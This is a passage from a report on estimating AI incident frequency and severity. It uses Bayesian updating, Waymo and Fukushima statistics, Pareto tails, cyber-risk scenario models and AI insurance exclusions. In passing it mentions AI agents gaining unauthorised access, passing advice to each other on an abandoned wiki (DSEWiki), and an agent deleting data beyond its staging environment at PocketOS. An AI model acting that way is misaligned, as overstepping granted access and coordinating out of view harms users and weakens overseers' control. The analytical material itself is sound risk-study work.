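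Analysts can correct for this by choosing the list of categories in advance and keeping those with no incidents in the calculation. This is difficult with new technology, because nobody may think of a category until an incident occurs in it. Few people would have listed "agents use an abandoned wiki as a message board" before 2026. The analyst can then use a broader category that an outsider would have chosen beforehand, such as unauthorised access by AI agents.

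### When use is growing

A year is a poor unit of exposure if use is growing quickly. Suppose that use of a system doubles every year for ten years, from 1 unit to 512, and that there is one incident in that time (invented figures). An analyst who uses the same prior and measures exposure in years expects 0.15 incidents next year. If the analyst measures exposure in units of use instead, the estimate is about 1.5, because next year's use will be 1,024 units, about as much as the 1,023 units of the previous ten years combined.

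The choice of exposure unit changes the forecast by a factor of ten, while the incident changes it by a factor of three. Without the incident, the two forecasts would have been 0.05 and 0.5. Measuring exposure in calendar years may therefore distort the forecast more than a wrong decision about whether to count a doubtful incident.

The forecast of 1.5 assumes that the risk per unit of use stays the same. The forecast is too high if each new version is safer, and may be too low if newer versions can do more damage. The analyst could look only at recent versions, but would then have less data.

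### A test on automated driving

Automated driving is the best place to try these methods, because at least one company publishes its exposure. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Three months earlier, Waymo's published city totals added up to 220.6 million, so nearly a fifth of those miles were driven in the latest quarter.

Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, using police reports and adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, applies the same approach to 56.7 million miles.

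| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

These figures count every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

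With so many miles driven, the choice of prior hardly matters. If an analyst starts from the human rate of 0.21 per million miles with little confidence (a = 0.5, which makes b about 2.4 million miles), the estimate after Waymo's three crashes is 3.5/273.7, or 0.013 per million miles. A fourth crash over the same distance would raise it by 29%, to 0.016, which is still 92% below the human benchmark. The Los Angeles crash in July would probably count as one more, because the count is of crashes the cars were involved in, regardless of who caused them.

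Fatal crashes are harder to assess. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reported that Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and that Waymo was not considered at fault in any. In two, human drivers hit empty Waymo cars from behind, once in stopped traffic and once as the Waymo slowed to turn into a car park. In the third, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown into the side of a Waymo.

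Three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles. The true rate is slightly lower, because the cars had driven further by August. If the analyst counts only crashes in which Waymo was at fault, the total is zero, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/271.3 million, which is also 1.1 per 100 million miles. With the a = 0.5, b = 0 prior, the best estimate per 100 million miles is 1.3 if all three crashes are counted and 0.18 if only at-fault crashes are, a sevenfold difference due entirely to the counting rule.

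Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of fatal crashes. For example, if human drivers were involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles (an invented figure), they would be expected to have 2.7 over the distance Waymo has driven. At the same rate, Waymo would have a 7% chance of having none, and three would be about the expected number.

Causal attribution differs from both involvement and fault. A car that another driver hits from behind in standstill traffic is involved in the crash, but it would be odd to say its automated driving caused the harm. A system can also contribute to a crash without being at fault. In Denver on 27 August, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Police cited the driver for following too closely. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while the company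 said it had stopped for a pedestrian. If the drivers were right, the Waymo's stop might pass the but-for test, meaning that the crash would not have happened without it, even though another driver was legally at fault. A count of attributed harm should usually fall between a count based on involvement and one based on fault.

Crash involvement is a useful measure because analysts can count it the same way for Waymo's vehicles and human drivers. Waymo does not publish who was at fault because it considers fault a legal determination. Comparing only Waymo's at-fault crashes with all human crashes would be unfair to the human drivers, many of whom were also hit by someone else.

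Other counting rules matter just as much. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covered about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of crashes a person would normally report to the police was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Companies have to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers first decided which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported. Only 22% of 736 reports about automated vehicles qualified. If the same share applied to Waymo, skipping this step would have multiplied its crash count by about 4.5 and made its rate appear about 45% higher than the human one.

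A crash rate can count either crashes or the vehicles in them. The United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, which works out to 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so comparing its rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

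The result for injuries holds under reasonable changes to the method. For example, Waymo raises the human benchmark to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, its rate of injury crashes would still be 74% below the benchmark. Waymo's own choices are also unlikely to explain the difference, because the independent study found a similar figure. But the IIHS researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies do not have to publish comparable mileage.

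### What Fukushima did to nuclear estimates

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Nuclear accidents are a useful precedent because severe ones are rare and the exposure is well known. Analysts measure it in reactor-years, each equal to one reactor operating for one year.

Before the Fukushima accident, engineers' models typically predicted one core melt every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years. Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, compared this with the record of 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or one every 1,300 or so. He counted the three Fukushima reactors separately, and counting them as one accident gives one every 1,600.

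Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of nine or more accidents in that time would be about 1 in 50,000. In *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, Raju (2016) tested the industry's figures with Bayesian methods and also concluded that the record ruled them out, even allowing for differences in safety between periods and regions.

Part of the problem was that the models left out some accident scenarios. According to Lévêque, safety assessments generally assumed that a plant would regain electrical power within 24 hours, but Fukushima was without it for 11 days. He still recommends combining the models with the record. In a Gamma-Poisson model, an analyst who suspects that a prediction leaves out important scenarios can give it little weight by choosing a small value of b.

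*How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) applied four models to a list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, counting Fukushima as one accident. The Gamma-Poisson model used a prior of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, taken from an American safety study. Before Fukushima, there had been nine core melts in about 14,600 reactor-years, so the estimate was (1 + 9)/(10,000 + 14,600), or 41 per 100,000 reactor-years. Fukushima alone would have raised this by 10%, but over 400 reactors also operated for another year, which reduced the increase to 8%.

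| Model | Core melts per 100,000 reactor-years, 2010 | After Fukushima, 2011 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no prior | 62 | 67 | 8% higher |
| Gamma-Poisson | 41 | 44 | 8% higher |
| Steady downward trend | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 times as high |
| More weight on recent years | 4.4 | 195 | 44 times as high |

(The paper's abstract describes the last increase as tenfold, which doesn't match its own results.)

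The first two models treat a reactor from 1960 as equivalent to one from 2010. Six of the ten accidents had happened by 1979, when the world had far fewer reactors, so the risk per reactor had probably fallen. The third model allows for this with a rate that falls by about 11% a year. An accident in 2011 was much more surprising under this model than under the first two, so it changed the estimate more.

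The fourth model reduces the weight of past data by about 19% each year, so a ten-year-old accident counts for about an eighth as much as a new one. The previous core melt on the list, in 1989, had almost no weight by 2011. Fukushima therefore affected the estimate as a first incident would under a prior with a very small a.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer this model, partly because a statistical test rejected the assumption that the accidents were independent. They argue that the large jump is realistic because Fukushima exposed weaknesses that other plants probably share. Evidence of past tsunamis more than ten metres high had been available since the 1980s, but the operator and the regulator had ignored it. This is a good argument for an increase larger than 8%, because an accident can reveal a shared fault as well as add to the count. But the size of the jump is hard to accept, because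 the new rate implies a core melt about every 14 months across the 433 reactors then in operation, when there had been only ten in 53 years.

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, doubted that the few nuclear accidents rated on the official international scale could support firm conclusions, so they collected 174 accidents with an estimated cost. They noted that a long-run average overstates the current risk if the rate has been falling. For accidents that cost at least $20 million, they found that the rate per reactor fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl accident in 1986 and then stayed roughly level. They estimated this later rate at 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide.

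Of these accidents, 59 happened after 1980, so Fukushima raised the count for that period by less than 2%. It mainly changed the estimate of severity. Counting a broad category of accidents makes the frequency estimate more reliable, but the analyst then needs a separate model of severity to estimate how often the worst accidents will occur. Wheatley and colleagues first estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) used a larger set of 216 events and gave a range of 60 to 150 years.

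Researchers also still disagree about how much the nuclear industry has learned from its accidents, even after more than 14,000 reactor-years of operation. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. Analysts of AI incidents have only a few years of data and no reliable measure of exposure, so they should not expect to settle the trend in AI incidents.

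### Forecasting the number of AI incidents

A team at an AI forecasting hackathon tried to predict how many incidents the AI Incident Database would record each year. They fitted a Poisson model to the yearly totals, allowed for faster growth from about 2021, and gave recent years extra weight. They forecast that the yearly number would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030, which means growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years. Recorded incidents rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, which is within that range but is only one year's result.

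When the team tested the method on 2022 to 2024, it did not always beat a simple average of recent years, but it did much better in 2024, when the count rose sharply. The model also assumes indefinite growth, which the team acknowledged is unrealistic.

The forecast predicts the number of database entries without measuring exposure, so it does not estimate a frequency. It also provides very little information about large incidents, because a disaster recorded as one entry would hardly change a yearly total of several hundred.

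The model also assumes that incidents occur independently, but one discovery can prompt searches that turn up many older cases, as happened after DSEWiki. An analyst who treated each new finding as independent would mistake the increase in searching for a sudden jump in the frequency of incidents.

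## How does one incident change the expected loss?

A large incident adds one to the count, just as a small one would, so it may barely change the estimated frequency, but it can change the estimated average severity far more. Expected loss is frequency times average severity, so a single incident can double or triple the estimated loss while raising the estimated frequency by only a few per cent.

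### Adding one event to a record of twenty

In this invented example, a type of AI system has caused 20 incidents in ten years with losses of at least 1 unit, where a unit might be $1 million. The analyst assumes that the losses follow a Pareto distribution, the simple heavy-tailed model described earlier, and has to estimate its tail index, α. The usual method, maximum likelihood, chooses the α that makes the recorded losses most probable. With losses measured in units, it gives:

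α = number of losses ÷ sum of their natural logarithms

The 20 logarithms add up to 14, so α is 20/14, or 1.43. The average loss is α/(α − 1), or 3.3 units.

Suppose the same ten years had included one more incident, with a loss of 100 units. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so α falls to 21/18.6, or 1.13, and the average loss rises to 8.8 units. If the extra loss had been 1,000 units, α would be 1.004 and the average loss about 228 units.

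The last figure is so large because the average becomes infinite as α falls to 1. About 96% of it comes from the part of losses above 10,000 units, ten times the largest loss in the record. Under the fitted distribution, a loss of that size would happen only about once in 5,000 years. The analyst can remove this part by assuming that no loss exceeds a cap, H, which changes the average to:

average loss = 1 + (1 − H^(1 − α))/(α − 1)

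| Record (invented) | Incidents a year | α | Average loss, no cap | Average loss, cap of 10,000 | Expected yearly loss, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 losses | 2.0 | 1.43 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| With a loss of 100 added | 2.1 | 1.13 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 13.4 |
| With a loss of 1,000 added | 2.1 | 1.004 | 228 | 10.0 | 21.1 |

The frequency rises by 5% in both cases, but the expected yearly loss doubles in one and more than triples in the other. An extra loss of 2 units would have raised the expected yearly loss by only about 5%, to 6.9.

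### Choosing a cap

The cap hardly affects the original record, but it largely determines the result after a very large loss.

| Cap on each loss, in units | Average loss, 20 losses | With a loss of 100 added | With a loss of 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| None | 3.3 | 8.8 | 228 |

A rough cap is much better than no cap. Setting the cap 100 times too high, at 1,000,000 units instead of 10,000, overstates the average in the last column by 44%, while using no cap overstates it by a factor of 23.

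Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain that when the largest possible loss is far above any recorded loss, the data alone will not reveal the cap, and a bounded distribution looks just like an unbounded one. The fitted α can then fall below 1, implying an infinite average, even though the true average is finite. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) describes this problem in pandemic deaths, which appear to have an infinite average although the world's population limits them.

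The limit has to come from outside the data. Taleb and Cirillo list natural limits such as the value of a company for its own losses, the size of a loan for credit losses and the world's population for deaths in war. For an AI agent, the analyst could start with the money and data the agent can reach. But people can easily misjudge that reach. At PocketOS, a limit based on the staging environment would have been far too low.

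Trout and colleagues argue that red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, can put an upper limit on severity. If a system refuses to make unauthorised payments under sustained attack, the analyst has some reason to exclude the largest payment losses. But a later attacker may find a method the testers missed, so this limit is less firm than one set by a bank balance.

A cap on each customer's loss also does not cap the total loss from one event. Taleb and Cirillo give the example of a reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers. Each of its contracts has a maximum payment, but many contracts may cover the same source of risk. Similarly, if 1,000 firms use the same AI model and each can lose at most $10 million, a fault in the model could cost them up to $10 billion in total.

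The size of the cap affects the average loss more than the method of applying it does. The calculations above count any loss beyond the cap as equal to the cap. Another method excludes those losses and rescales the remaining probabilities. Taleb and Cirillo prefer a smooth method, which stretches the scale near the cap so that the analyst can fit an unbounded tail and then convert the result back. With α at 1.004 and a cap of 10,000 units, the three methods give averages of 10.0, 9.1 and 9.5, respectively.

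### How uncertain is the estimate?

With so few losses, the tail index remains very uncertain. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows how to judge the error from the width of the likelihood, which is how quickly the data become less probable as α moves away from its best value. For a Pareto tail, the standard error is α divided by the square root of the number of losses. With 21 losses that is about 22% of α. The exact 95% intervals are:

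| Record (invented) | Best estimate of α | 95% interval for α | Average loss over that interval, cap of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 losses | 1.43 | 0.87 to 2.12 | 1.9 to 19 |
| With a loss of 100 added | 1.13 | 0.70 to 1.66 | 2.5 to 51 |
| With a loss of 1,000 added | 1.004 | 0.62 to 1.48 | 3.1 to 85 |

All three intervals for α include values below 1, so without a cap, the analyst could not have ruled out an infinite average even before the large loss. The ranges for the average loss overlap so much that the data are consistent with no change. The large event changes the best estimate a lot, but it does not establish that the system is more dangerous than the first 20 losses suggested. Halving the width of the interval for α would take about four times as many losses.

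These intervals also assume that the losses follow a Pareto distribution. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) warns that fitting a power law to data does not show that the data follow one, and recommends testing the fit and comparing it with other distributions. Some of the datasets examined in the paper were consistent with a power law, while others ruled it out. With only 21 losses, such a test would detect only the largest departures from a Pareto distribution.

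### The event as evidence between two models

So far the analyst has used one model and adjusted its tail. A large event can also be evidence about which of two models is right. Suppose that, under a safe model, several independent safeguards would all have to fail for a disaster to happen, and the chance is 0.1% a year. Under a dangerous model, the safeguards share a weakness, and the chance is 5% a year. The analyst initially gives the dangerous model a 5% probability. (All these figures are invented.)

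The chance of a disaster in the first year is the average of the two rates, weighted by their probabilities:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.35%

If a disaster happens, it was 50 times as likely under the dangerous model as under the safe one. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the dangerous model rise from 1 to 19 to 50 to 19, which is a probability of about 72%. The chance of another disaster next year is then:

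0.28 × 0.1% + 0.72 × 5% = about 3.7%

One event has raised the estimated risk about tenfold. If such a disaster causes 1,000 units of loss, the expected annual loss from disasters rises from about 3.5 units to 37.

This estimate would fall slowly. A year without a disaster is only slightly more likely under the safe model (99.9%) than under the dangerous one (95%), so the probability of the dangerous model would take about 78 such years to return to 5%. Engineers could learn much faster by checking directly whether the safeguards share a weakness.

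Doubt about attribution makes the update smaller. If the analyst considers all the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that the AI system caused the disaster, the probability of the dangerous model is about 45% instead of 72%, and next year's risk is about 2.3%.

The result also depends on the prior. An analyst who had given the dangerous model a probability of 0.5% would raise it to 20% after a fully attributed disaster, and next year's risk would be 1.1%. An analyst who had never considered the dangerous model would have to treat the disaster as a 1-in-1,000 misfortune and would leave the risk estimate unchanged.

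Weighting predictions in this way is called Bayesian model averaging. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts at a 22-person workshop were moving towards using several models of AI risk instead of one. Weather forecasters already combine models like this, and they can check them against the weather every day and adjust the weights. Large AI incidents are too rare for that, so the weights on AI risk models depend much more on judgement.

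### Is the event just an outlier?

One objection to the tail estimate is that it depends too heavily on a single loss. In the example, the 1,000-unit loss contributes 6.9 of the 20.9 in the sum of logarithms, about a third. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) makes this criticism of maximum likelihood in banking, where operational risk means the risk of losses from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It objects to the method because some single observations can have unlimited influence on the result, and it recommends robust methods, which limit that influence. The paper also questions how relevant a very large loss is to future losses, particularly if it happened at another bank.

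Early reports of AI incidents may overstate a loss, as Crane's first account of the PocketOS deletion did. In the invented record, mistaking a loss of 100 units for one of 1,000 would raise the expected yearly loss from 13.4 to 21.1. The analyst should check the amount and the attribution before fitting a model. A loss at a company with different safeguards may also deserve less weight.

If the large loss is real and relevant, limiting its influence removes much of the evidence about the tail, because the other 20 losses provide little evidence about losses above 100 units. It is better to publish the estimate with and without the large loss, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on it.

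How improbable the incident was also helps test the model. With α at 1.43 and two incidents a year, a loss above 1,000 units should happen about once in 9,700 years. This figure is too extreme because it treats α as known. Averaging over the uncertainty in α gives about once in 1,500 years. Even after the analyst adds the event and refits the tail, a loss this large should happen only about once in 490 years, so the chance of seeing one over ten years was 2%. The event may have been bad luck, or the largest losses may follow a different distribution from the others.

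### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette, who co-wrote the nuclear accident studies discussed earlier, calls such events "dragon kings". In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009), he argued that in many complex systems the most extreme events are larger than the tail of the other events would predict. *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes* (2024) explains that "king" refers to an event's exceptional size and "dragon" to its unusual origin. Stock market crashes are a main example.

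*Dragon-kings* (2012) attributes some extreme events to an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in ordinary events. AI systems could have such mechanisms. Most failures of a coding agent affect one customer, but a faulty update to a shared model could affect thousands at once. Agents that pass advice to each other, as those on DSEWiki did, might also spread one agent's mistake to many others. The losses from these events might be only weakly related to the tail of the loss distribution for ordinary failures.

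If the 1,000-unit loss was a dragon king, the analyst should not use it to refit α. But the loss still counts. The researchers who study dragon kings stopped calling them outliers precisely because people usually discard outliers as errors. The analyst should leave the ordinary losses at 6.6 units a year and add a separate term for the new mechanism:

expected yearly loss = 6.6 + (rate of dragon kings × 1,000)

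With very little prior knowledge, the Gamma-Poisson method gives a rate of 0.15 a year after one event in ten years. The total is then about 157 units a year, more than seven times the 21.1 from the refitted tail. A company that calls its disaster a one-off with a special cause may therefore be giving a reason to raise the estimate. The total is extremely uncertain, since the 95% interval for the rate gives totals from about 17 to 475 units a year. The best estimate is also probably too high, because the analyst created the category after seeing an event in it.

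If the company finds the mechanism and removes it, the extra term should fall sharply. Engineers can't reduce a general tail this way, because it has no single cause. It is therefore useful in practice to find out whether a large incident was a dragon king. That requires evidence from the technical investigation, because the loss figures alone are rarely enough to tell.

Even researchers who take the idea seriously accept that dragon kings are hard to identify. The 2009 paper says no single method can detect them. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) notes that they are difficult to tell from ordinary large events and that the evidence is inconclusive in several cases. Researchers still disagree, for example, about whether the largest earthquakes are dragon kings, although they have records of far more earthquakes than AI incidents.

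### Can an analyst trust any average?

Taleb and Cirillo write that if α appears to be below 1, the average of the recorded losses is essentially useless for inference. That average is usually too low until a rare extreme event occurs, and then it jumps. In the invented record, the 1,000-unit loss alone adds 100 units a year to the plain ten-year average, while the capped model gives a total of only 21.1.

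A stable average of past losses offers little reassurance because, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out, the average of any real record is finite, even if the underlying average is not. Measures of variability have the same problem. When *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) used the smooth method to allow for wars larger than any in the historical record, the standard deviation of war casualties was about 2.8 times the figure calculated directly from the data.

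This criticism applies most strongly to the plain average. The capped Pareto model partly addresses it by including losses larger than any yet seen. But the estimate then depends on α and the cap, and the record determines neither of them well, so the analyst needs other information to set them.

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends that analysts publish figures for the tail of the loss distribution only if they can defend the distribution they used. Otherwise, it recommends that they describe stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share, and give bounds on the loss. The expected loss can be small even when a severe outcome is possible, so publishing it alone may give false reassurance.

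### Using a prior for the tail index

One source of information is experience with similar technologies. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006), in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*, show how a bank can combine its few large losses with expert opinion. They describe the prior for α with a gamma distribution, as the Gamma-Poisson method does for a frequency. If the prior mean is a/b, the estimate after n losses is:

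α = (a + n) ÷ (b + sum of the logarithms of the losses)

The prior works like an earlier record of *a* losses whose logarithms add up to *b*. Suppose an analyst estimates α at 1.5 from older kinds of software failure and gives that estimate as much weight as 30 losses. Then *a* = 30 and *b* = 20 (both values are invented).

| Record (invented) | α, no prior | α, with prior | Expected yearly loss, no prior | Expected yearly loss, with prior |
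|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 losses | 1.43 | 1.47 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| With a loss of 100 added | 1.13 | 1.32 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| With a loss of 1,000 added | 1.004 | 1.25 | 21.1 | 9.7 |

Both columns of expected loss use the cap of 10,000 units. The 1,000-unit loss raises the expected yearly loss by 57% with the prior, but more than triples it without the prior.

Shevchenko and Wüthrich tested the method on simulated losses with a true α of 4, starting from an expert's estimate of 5. With few losses, the Bayesian estimates were much more stable than the maximum likelihood estimates, and the two converged as losses accumulated. But the expert's estimate was fairly close to the true value. If older software is a poor guide to AI, a prior based on it could produce an estimate that is stable but wrong.

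The method also lets an analyst exclude an infinite average by setting a minimum for α. The paper's example uses a minimum of 2. The estimate of α then cannot fall below 2, however bad the losses, and the worst 1% of events can never account for more than 10% of the expected loss. An analyst who set such a minimum for AI would rule out a very heavy tail before seeing any data. Setting the minimum just above 1, or using a cap, assumes much less.

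An analyst can combine these kinds of evidence. *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data* (2009) describes a Pareto model in which losses across the industry set the prior, and a bank's own losses and its experts' opinions update it. An AI company could use other companies' incidents to set its prior, if those incidents were comparable and public.

### Building the estimate from scenarios

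Where there are almost no past losses, analysts can break a possible disaster into steps and estimate each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to spying by states. For each kind, they multiplied four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

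They first estimated these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using past data and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty in two cybersecurity tests. This let them convert test results into expected harm in dollars.

The estimates came from expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. Nine cybersecurity experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons and gave new estimates, a procedure known as a Delphi study. One scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, could require 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts for the other eight scenarios. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random combinations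 of the estimates to produce a range for the expected yearly loss.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss. But in the ransomware scenario, which had estimates from both human experts and a language model, the experts' estimate of the increase was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Their estimates of probabilities were mostly similar, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, differed. Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert gave a value a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

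The model also only partly solves the problem of the cap. The researchers fitted each expert's answers with distributions that have a fixed minimum and maximum, which prevents impossible values. The experts' ranges therefore help set the largest loss the model allows, and an expert who can't imagine a very large loss will exclude it. The published ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly loss, so they don't show how large a single attack could be.

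One incident can change a scenario model in more detail than it changes a fitted tail, because the analyst can use what investigators learned about the cause as well as the size of the loss. In an invented example, 50 attackers each make four attempts a year, and a successful attack costs $2 million. An attack needs three steps, with chances of 50%, 50% and 20%, so 5% of attempts succeed and the expected loss is $20 million a year. Investigators of one attack then find that an AI system made the third step much easier. If experts raise its chance from 20% to 60%, the expected loss triples to $60 million. But one success shows only that a step is possible, so the experts still have to judge how often it would work.

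*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables by their probabilities, to track how close a risk is to a level society will not accept. New evidence about one variable then changes the estimates for the variables that depend on it. Jackson and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote that paper, note that such networks can represent defences as well as attacks but can't directly represent feedback, such as attackers adapting to a new defence. Most participants in their workshop thought that significant new evidence, such as a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

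Expert elicitation is weakest where nothing comparable has happened. Experts on cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that there is no similar database for biological attacks, so experts have to reason about attacks that have never occurred. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to spread probabilities over five levels of harm, and describe the results as beliefs, not calibrated frequencies.

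Scenario models can also leave out the path that a disaster takes. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A large incident is a rare chance to check a model for such gaps. If the analysts had modelled the path it followed, they can correct the probabilities along that path. If they had left that path out, their total was too low, and they should look for other missing paths before trusting a new figure.

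## What do insurers, forecasters and governments do after an incident?

After an incident, people change their behavior as well as their risk estimates. Insurers rewrite policies, developers retrain models or hold them back, and governments demand faster incident reporting. Some of these responses reduce the risk, while others only change who pays for the harm.

If an incident multiplies the estimated rate by k, the response must remove a fraction 1 − 1/k of the risk to return the estimate to its earlier value.

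| Effect of the incident on the estimate | Share of the risk the response must remove |
|---|---|
| 1.05 times higher | 5% |
| 1.5 times higher | 33% |
| 3 times higher | 67% |
| 10 times higher | 90% |

A first incident can triple the estimated frequency of incidents if the analyst knew almost nothing beforehand. The response must then remove two thirds of the risk to return the estimate to its earlier level. Two independent safeguards that each stop 40% of incidents would fall just short, because 36% of the risk (0.6 × 0.6) would remain. If use of the system doubles meanwhile, the response must remove five sixths of the risk per use to return the expected number of incidents to its earlier level.

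### How insurers limit their losses

Most business insurance policies don't mention AI. They may cover harm from an AI agent because nothing in the wording excludes it, which insurers call silent cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* report republished by Hindustan Times. Insurers have not charged separately for that risk and can't easily tell how much of it they hold.

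In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) includes a description of them from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

| Form | Part of the insurance | Harm it excludes |
|---|---|---|
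| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO's definition of generative AI covers any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, including code. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition treats a chatbot that answers questions the same way as an agent that moves money. Verisk is considering further exclusions for agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. It applies to almost any use of AI, and even to a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

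It is not yet clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability in state filings by mid-2026. But a filing only gives an insurer the option to use the wording. The insurer AIG, for example, told *The Wall Street Journal* that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. In July, the Verisk executive who helped write the exclusions told *Insurance Journal* that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

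An insurer that relies on an AI exclusion has to show that AI was involved in the loss. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that start with a fault in the underlying model, but acknowledge that without good logs it is often impossible to tell such a fault from a customer's configuration error. Exclusions could also affect the incident record, because a company that could lose its cover by establishing that its agent caused the damage has less reason to investigate.

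Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026, the head of its broking business wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that Marsh would advise its clients to look for cover elsewhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes Marsh's chief executive warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in insurers continuing to offer AI cover.

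### One large loss or thousands of small ones

Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million, but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. If 10,000 customers each claimed a hypothetical $1 million, the total would be $10 billion, while the whole cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion in 2025.

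The cost to an insurer also depends on how the policy counts events. Under a hypothetical policy, the customer pays the first $500,000 of losses from each event and the insurer pays the rest, up to $10 million per event. A faulty model then causes 100 losses of $1 million each. The insurer pays $10 million if these count as one event, but $500,000 for each loss, or $50 million in total, if they count as 100 events. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify whether, for example, similar errors from one bad dataset count as one event.

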